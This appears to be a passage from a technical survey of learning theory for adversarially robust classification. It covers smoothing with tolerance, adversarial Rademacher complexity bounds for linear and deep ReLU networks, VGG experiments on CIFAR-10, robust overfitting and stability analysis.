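Suppose the smoothed classifier is wrong at some z within ε of x. Then the original classifier is wrong on at least half of the ball of radius γε around z. This ball lies inside the ball of radius (1 + γ)ε around x and fills a share (γ/(1 + γ))^d of it. In the plane with γ = 0.1, the errors therefore cover at least 1/242 of the larger disc. A finite set of points in the disc can hit every error region of that size, so the smoothed classifier can make a robust error only if the original one is wrong at one of these points. The bound for at most k perturbations per input now applies, with log k of order log V + d log(1 + 1/γ). Uniform convergence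 therefore works here, because tolerance lets the proof replace infinitely many perturbations with finitely many. The points are used only in the proof, so the learner does not need to know them.

Smoothing removes the errors behind the first counterexample of the previous section, because those classifiers were wrong only at isolated hidden points, which never form a majority in any ball. Smoothing is necessary in general, since Ashtiani and colleagues also construct classes of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn, even with tolerance and ordinary balls as perturbation sets.

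Smoothing does not change the predictions of a halfspace. More than half of a ball lies on the same side of the boundary as its centre, so the majority label is the centre's own label. Robust ERM at the larger radius is therefore a tolerant learner without smoothing.

The following table compares the realizable bounds for halfspaces on MNIST images, with γ = 0.1. It leaves out constants, the confidence term and further logarithms.

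| Learner | Sample size, times α | For V = 785 | Runs of robust ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosting (2019) | V·V\* | 615,000 | one for each subset of order V examples |
| Bagging (2026) | V | 785 | order V\* |
| Smoothing with tolerance (2025) | V(log V + d log(1 + 1/γ)) | 1.48 million | 1 |

Since the results of 2026, tolerance no longer reduces the number of examples. It still has the advantages of needing one run of robust ERM instead of order V\* runs and of producing a result close to a member of the class. With noisy labels, the simplest version lays a grid over the input space. The learner runs robust ERM only on the grid points within (1 + γ)ε of each training input, then gives every new input the label of its nearest grid point. If that grid point is within γε of the new input, the rest of the proof follows from the triangle inequality. In the plane with γ = 0.1 and an ℓ2 attack,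 each training input has about 190 grid points to check. This number grows exponentially with d, so in high dimension the learner needs a fast procedure for robust ERM instead of checking every grid point.

Tolerance also simplifies learning from unlabelled inputs. In the realizable case, the learner runs robust ERM on every possible labelling of the unlabelled set, keeps the classifiers that fit robustly, and uses the labelled examples only to choose among them. The number of labels it needs is proportional, up to logarithms, to the largest number of inputs that H can label in every possible way while giving each input's entire enlarged perturbation set a single label. For halfspaces and ℓ2 attacks, as Montasser and colleagues noted in 2019, this kind of number is a standard measure of complexity at a given margin. It is at most R²/ε² for boundaries through the origin and inputs of norm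 at most R. With R = 10 and ε = 1, the bound is 100 even in a million dimensions. However, trying all labellings of n inputs takes 2ⁿ runs of robust ERM.

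## Neural networks

Neural networks have no formula for the worst perturbation, so theorists have to bound their adversarial complexity without knowing which perturbation the adversary will choose. As with linear classifiers, this complexity can grow like √d under an ℓ∞ attack even when the weights are bounded.

### The √d lower bound

Yin and colleagues consider networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values inside the network with zero. They limit the product of the layers' spectral norms to some number S. (The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector.) Under an ℓ∞ attack, the complexity of the attacked scores is then at least

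c · S · (R + ε√d) / √n,

where R is the root-mean-square ℓ2 norm of the training inputs and c is a universal constant. Without an attack, a 2017 bound by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky depends on the dimension only through a logarithm, although it also limits a second norm of each weight matrix.

The proof relies on the class containing linear functions. A ReLU network can compute ⟨w, x⟩ because every number t equals max(t, 0) − max(−t, 0). The first layer computes ⟨w, x⟩ and −⟨w, x⟩, the middle layers pass on the positive parts of these values unchanged, and the last layer subtracts one from the other. The first layer has spectral norm √2·‖w‖₂, the last has √2 and the others have 1, so the product of the norms is 2‖w‖₂. The class therefore contains every linear function with ‖w‖₂ ≤ S/2. Adding functions to a class never lowers its Rademacher complexity, so the lower bound for linear classifiers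 with bounded weights also holds for the network class.

As with linear classifiers, how much the attack term matters depends on the scale of the data. A typical CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 norm of about 30, and ε√d is 1.74 at ε = 8/255. R + ε√d is therefore only about 6% larger than R, despite the factor √d.

### Surrogate losses

The first upper bounds avoided the inner maximum by replacing the robust loss with a larger loss that is easier to analyse. Khim and Loh's version, the tree transform, splits the network into paths from input to output and lets the adversary choose a different perturbation for each path.

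Letting the adversary choose a different x′ for each neuron can make it much too strong. Take the network max(x + 1, 0) − max(x, 0), an input x = 0.5 with label +1, and ε = 0.5. The output is exactly 1 for every x′ between 0 and 1, so the attack has no effect. But if the adversary can use x′ = 0 for the first neuron and x′ = 1 for the second, the output is 1 − 1 = 0, which counts as an error.

For networks with one hidden layer, Yin and colleagues use a surrogate that Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang designed to certify robustness. An ℓ∞ attack can change a score by at most ε times the largest ℓ1 norm of the score's gradient. This gradient depends on which hidden neurons are active, and there are too many combinations to check. The surrogate therefore bounds the change from above with a semidefinite program, a convex optimization problem over matrices.

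The resulting penalty depends on the weights but not on the input, so it lowers every score by the same amount, like ε‖w‖∗ for a linear classifier. It adds 2εb₁b₂/(γ√n) to the risk bound, where γ is the margin, b₁ limits the sum of the absolute first-layer weights and b₂ limits a norm of the second layer. This term has no dimension factor, so the finding about ℓ1 norms for linear classifiers also holds here, at least for this surrogate. In an experiment on MNIST with a four-layer network, an ℓ1 penalty also reduced the gap under a PGD attack.

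A surrogate loss that is never smaller than the robust loss gives a valid upper bound on robust risk. But *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that this doesn't bound the robust generalization gap, because it compares robust risk with the surrogate loss on the training set rather than the robust loss. In the two-neuron example, the surrogate counts a training error where the network makes none. A third surrogate, by Gao and Wang, uses the loss after a single gradient step. That loss can be smaller than the worst-case loss, and the bound goes to infinity as the smallest allowed gradient approaches zero.

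### One hidden layer without a surrogate

Awasthi and colleagues bounded the robust loss itself for one hidden layer of m neurons. Each neuron has incoming weights of ℓp norm at most W, and the absolute output weights add up to at most Λ. For ReLU and similar activations, the complexity of the attacked scores is at most

ΛWD(R + ε)/√n · (1 + √(d(m + 1) log 36)),

where D is the same dimension factor as for linear classifiers and R is now the largest norm of a training input, measured in the norm of the attack. The last factor is new. For MNIST images and 100 neurons it is about 534, which multiplies the predicted sample size by 285,000. It remains when ε = 0, so it comes from the method of proof and not from the adversary. Awasthi and colleagues themselves call the dependence on the number of neurons "problematic".

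They also looked for a bound without this factor by studying the worst perturbation. As in the linear case, at least one worst perturbation uses the whole radius ε if the input's norm is at least ε or the network has fewer neurons than input coordinates. For ℓ2 attacks there is an explicit formula, but we can use it only if we already know which neurons are positive, zero or negative at the attacked input.

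The second bound therefore groups the training inputs by this pattern of signs. It replaces the last factor with C√Π, where C is the number of ways the weights can divide the sample into groups and Π is the largest possible number of groups. Under further assumptions, Π is at most m^O(1/ε²). This removes the dimension but can make the bound very large, since with ε = 0.1 the exponent is 100 times an unstated constant.

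### Covering deep networks

For deeper networks, the 2026 paper and the 2024 paper of Xiao and colleagues both use covering numbers. A cover is a finite list of functions such that every function in the class is within distance ζ of one on the list, measured on the training sample. The covering number is the length of the shortest such list, and its logarithm gives an upper bound on the Rademacher complexity.

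To cover the robust losses, we need to know how much they differ between two similar networks. Fix an example, let h₁ and h₂ be the two networks' losses as functions of the input, and suppose that h₁ has the larger worst-case loss. Let x̄ be the perturbed input where h₁ reaches it. The worst-case loss of h₂ is at least h₂(x̄), so

max h₁ − max h₂ ≤ h₁(x̄) − h₂(x̄).

If two networks have similar ordinary losses at every point in the perturbation set, their robust losses are also similar, so the proof does not require finding the worst-case input x̄. For a single weight w between −M and M and an input x of size at most B, covering the scores wx to within ζ takes about MB/ζ functions, which rises to about M(B + ε)/ζ when an attack can change the input by up to ε.

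In a network with several layers, x̄ depends on all the weights, including those of later layers. This is a problem because the standard proof covers the outputs of one layer at a time and assumes that the inputs stay fixed.

**A grid over the weights.** Xiao and colleagues (2026) cover the weight matrices instead of the outputs. They lay a grid over the possible matrices for each layer and replace the layers one at a time with their nearest grid points. Each replacement changes the output by a limited amount, whatever the input. The logarithm of the number of grid points is proportional to the number of weights, which is at most h² per layer if h is the width of the widest layer, counting the input. For l layers with Frobenius norms at most M₁, …, M_l (the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights) and an ℓ2 attack, the complexity is at most of order

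(B + ε) · h√(l log l) · M₁⋯M_l / √n.

An ℓ∞ attack adds a factor of √d, with B and ε measured in ℓ∞. Limiting the ℓ1 norm of each neuron's incoming weights removes this factor, as it does for linear classifiers, but makes the product of norms much larger. In the paper's plots for VGG-16, an older image classifier with 16 layers, the product of the Frobenius norms is between about 10¹² and 10¹⁵, while the product of the ℓ1-type norms is about 10²¹ to 10²². This increase far outweighs the factor of 55 saved on CIFAR-10.

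**Averages of simple matrices.** The 2024 paper needs far fewer matrices. If the absolute entries of a matrix add up to a, the matrix is a weighted average of matrices with a single nonzero entry of ±a, together with their negatives if necessary. The average of k random draws from these lies within about a/√k of the original in Frobenius norm. Only the logarithm of the layer's size enters the count of possible averages. (The paper's definition of a cover lets the approximating matrix depend on the input, which would be circular when the attacked input depends on the matrix. But closeness in Frobenius norm makes one matrix work for all inputs, so the proof can be repaired.)

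Let sᵢ and aᵢ limit the spectral norm and the sum of absolute weights in layer i. Up to logarithms, the complexity is at most of order

B̃ · s₁⋯s_l · ( Σ (aᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3) )^(3/2) / √n,

where B̃ is the largest ℓ2 norm of an attacked input. This is an early form of the 2017 bound of Bartlett and colleagues, with B̃ in place of the largest norm of a clean input. If every layer has the same ratio aᵢ/sᵢ, it grows with depth like l^(3/2), apart from the product of norms.

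The explicit dependence on width is only logarithmic, but the ratio aᵢ/sᵢ usually grows with width. It is about 4,600 for a 512 × 512 matrix of independent normal entries. Even so, for ten such layers the expression above is about half a billion times smaller than the one with Frobenius norms. (The grid argument is the older of the two. It first appeared in 2022, and the 2024 paper set out to improve on it.)

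Xiao and colleagues proved in 2024 that the upper bounds for standard and robust generalization are nearly identical. They concluded that "the complexity of standard and robust generalization is nearly identical", though their proof covers only the upper bounds. For CIFAR-10 images of typical norm, the bound rises by about 6% under attack if the weights and margin stay the same, which corresponds to about 12% more examples.

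### Weight norms and the measured gap

The 2026 paper compares its bound with 88 trained VGG networks of 11 to 19 layers. Adversarial training used 20 PGD steps at ε = 8/255, and the tests used 40. The results for VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 were as follows.

| Training method | Type of error | Training set | Test set | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Natural | 0% | 10.45% | 10.45 points |
| Ordinary | Robust | 100% | 100% | 0 |
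| Adversarial | Natural | 0% | 26.34% | 26.34 points |
| Adversarial | Robust | 0.02% | 58.92% | 58.90 points |

Xiao and colleagues treat each gap as roughly proportional to the product of two factors. The first, which depends on training, is the product of the weight norms divided by the margin. The second contains everything else in the bound, such as width, depth and attack radius. They attribute the rise from 10 to 26 points to larger weights and the rise from 26 to 59 points to the second factor.

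Some evidence supports the role of the weights. Adversarially trained networks had larger norm products in all four VGG architectures, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

The explanation for the rise from 26 to 59 points is weak because the natural and robust factors come from different proofs. Even at ε = 0, where the two gaps are the same, the robust factor is larger by a factor of h√(log l), which is at least 5,000 for a network with 19 layers and 3,072 inputs. The 2024 bound avoids this problem, but it raises the factor by only about 6%, while the measured gap more than doubled. Smaller margins probably explain part of the difference, as they did for linear classifiers on MNIST. The same network has smaller margins on attacked images than on clean ones, but the comparison uses one margin for both.

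The 2026 paper also tests weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. For VGG-16, decays between 0.003 and 0.007 gave the smallest robust gap but raised training error. At 0.009, error was 90% on both training and test pictures, no better than guessing among ten classes. Robust accuracy was highest at a much weaker decay, 0.0005, so, as with the ℓ1 penalty on linear classifiers, a smaller gap did not mean a better classifier.

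Even with the weight decay setting that produced the smallest weights, the reported norm measure after adversarial training was 6.0 × 10¹², compared with 1.9 × 10¹² after ordinary training. Xiao and colleagues suggest that networks with small weights cannot fit the attacked training images, so training is forced towards large weights, which lead to poor generalization. They have not tested this at scale.

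### Is any of these bounds below 1?

None of these bounds is below 1 on a real network. The 2026 paper reports values above 10⁹ for VGG networks on CIFAR-10. The other bounds come without such measurements, but we can calculate how small they could be. Each contains a factor of 1/γ, and γ cannot usefully exceed the largest margin that the weight norms allow, because every training image would then count as an error.

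For the 2024 bound, the largest possible margin is √2 · s₁⋯s_l · B̃. The complexity term is therefore at least (Σ (aᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3))^(3/2) / √(2n), ignoring constants and logarithms. With 19 layers and 50,000 images, this lower bound exceeds 1 if aᵢ/sᵢ is at least 4 in every layer. A layer that passes on k independent features with equal strength has a ratio of at least k, so the ratios in a useful network are unlikely to stay below 4. The same reasoning gives the other entries in the table.

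| Bound | Layers | Growth with size, apart from the norms | Smallest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, semidefinite surrogate | 2 | logarithmic | 13 on MNIST |
| Awasthi and colleagues, general bound | 2 | √(dm) | above 1 on MNIST from 5 hidden neurons |
| Xiao and colleagues, 2026 | l | h√(l log l) | above 10⁹ in the VGG experiments |
| Xiao and colleagues, 2024 | l | l^(3/2), logarithmic in width | above 1 on CIFAR-10 for 19 layers with ratios of at least 4 |

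A sharper proof would not make the bound based on Frobenius norms useful. The 2026 paper also proves that, for a suitable dataset and a network without nonlinear activations, the complexity of the attacked scores is at least of order (B + ε)M₁⋯M_l/√n. With norms as large as those of VGG-16, a bound of this size would fall below 1 only with more than 10²⁶ pictures.

Theorists disagree about how much this matters. Yin and colleagues argue that Rademacher bounds can match experimental results once we divide the norms by the margin, even if the plain bounds are loose. Awasthi and colleagues accept that existing robust bounds are vacuous in many settings but believe that better ones could show when robust generalization is possible. Nagarajan and Kolter's argument suggests otherwise, at least for two-sided bounds on natural risk.

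For robust risk, even a good bound may be large. The VGG-19 network has a gap of 59 percentage points, so a valid uniform bound for a class that contains it should be at least 0.59, unless the sample was unlucky. A bound of 0.6 would be an excellent result. It is harder to explain why some networks in the same class have much smaller gaps.

### Robust overfitting and stability

In robust overfitting, robust test accuracy peaks partway through training and then falls. Rice, Wong and Kolter documented this on several image datasets in 2020 and found that stopping at the peak did about as well as more elaborate training methods of the time. With the methods of 2020 and 2021, the robust gap on CIFAR-10 was still about 20 percentage points. It has since narrowed further, partly because newer networks fit the training set less closely.

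Some researchers argue from overfitting that uniform convergence is not enough, since a bound for a whole architecture is the same at every epoch. This objection is weaker against bounds that depend on the trained weights, because the weights change during training. If the norms of the weights grew along with the generalization gap after the best epoch, uniform convergence over networks with small norms could explain why early stopping helps. The 2026 experiments vary the sample size and the weight decay but don't track the norms and the gap at each epoch, so they don't show whether the two grow together.

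Stability analysis examines the training process. A learning algorithm is uniformly stable with constant β if replacing one training example changes the learned classifier's loss on any input by at most β. The expected generalization gap is then at most β, because the algorithm would have done almost as well on each training example without having seen it.

Suppose we run gradient descent on two training sets of n examples that differ in one example, using the same random choices in both runs. If the loss is convex and smooth and the steps are small, a step on a shared example never moves the two weight vectors further apart. Only a step on the example that differs can do this, and about T/n of the first T steps use that example. With step size η and gradients of length at most L, the expected distance between the weight vectors after T steps is at most 2ηLT/n, which shrinks as n grows.

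Robust losses are not smooth. For a linear classifier under an ℓ∞ attack, the term ε‖w‖₁ has a kink wherever a weight is zero. Suppose one weight is 0.001 in the first run and −0.001 in the second, with ε = η = 0.1. The attack term moves both weights 0.01 towards zero, so they overshoot to −0.009 and 0.009. A single step on the same example has increased the distance between them from 0.002 to 0.018, and a larger n does not prevent this. A network's robust loss can have similar kinks where the worst perturbation jumps from one point to another.

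Xiao and colleagues cite several studies from 2021 to 2024 that suggest this lack of smoothness as a cause of poor robust generalization. Unlike a bound for the whole class, a stability guarantee can get worse as training continues, which is an advantage because the robust gap also grows. Stability also fits the robust logistic regression experiment described at the start, where the gap grew with both the number of iterations and ε.

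But stability also gives only an upper bound, so unstable weights need not produce a gap. As noted earlier, when a linear classifier's loss is linear in the score, the attack term adds nothing to the gap, however much its kinks disturb the weights. For networks, the loss is also not convex, so even steps on shared examples can move the weights of the two runs apart, which weakens the guarantee further.
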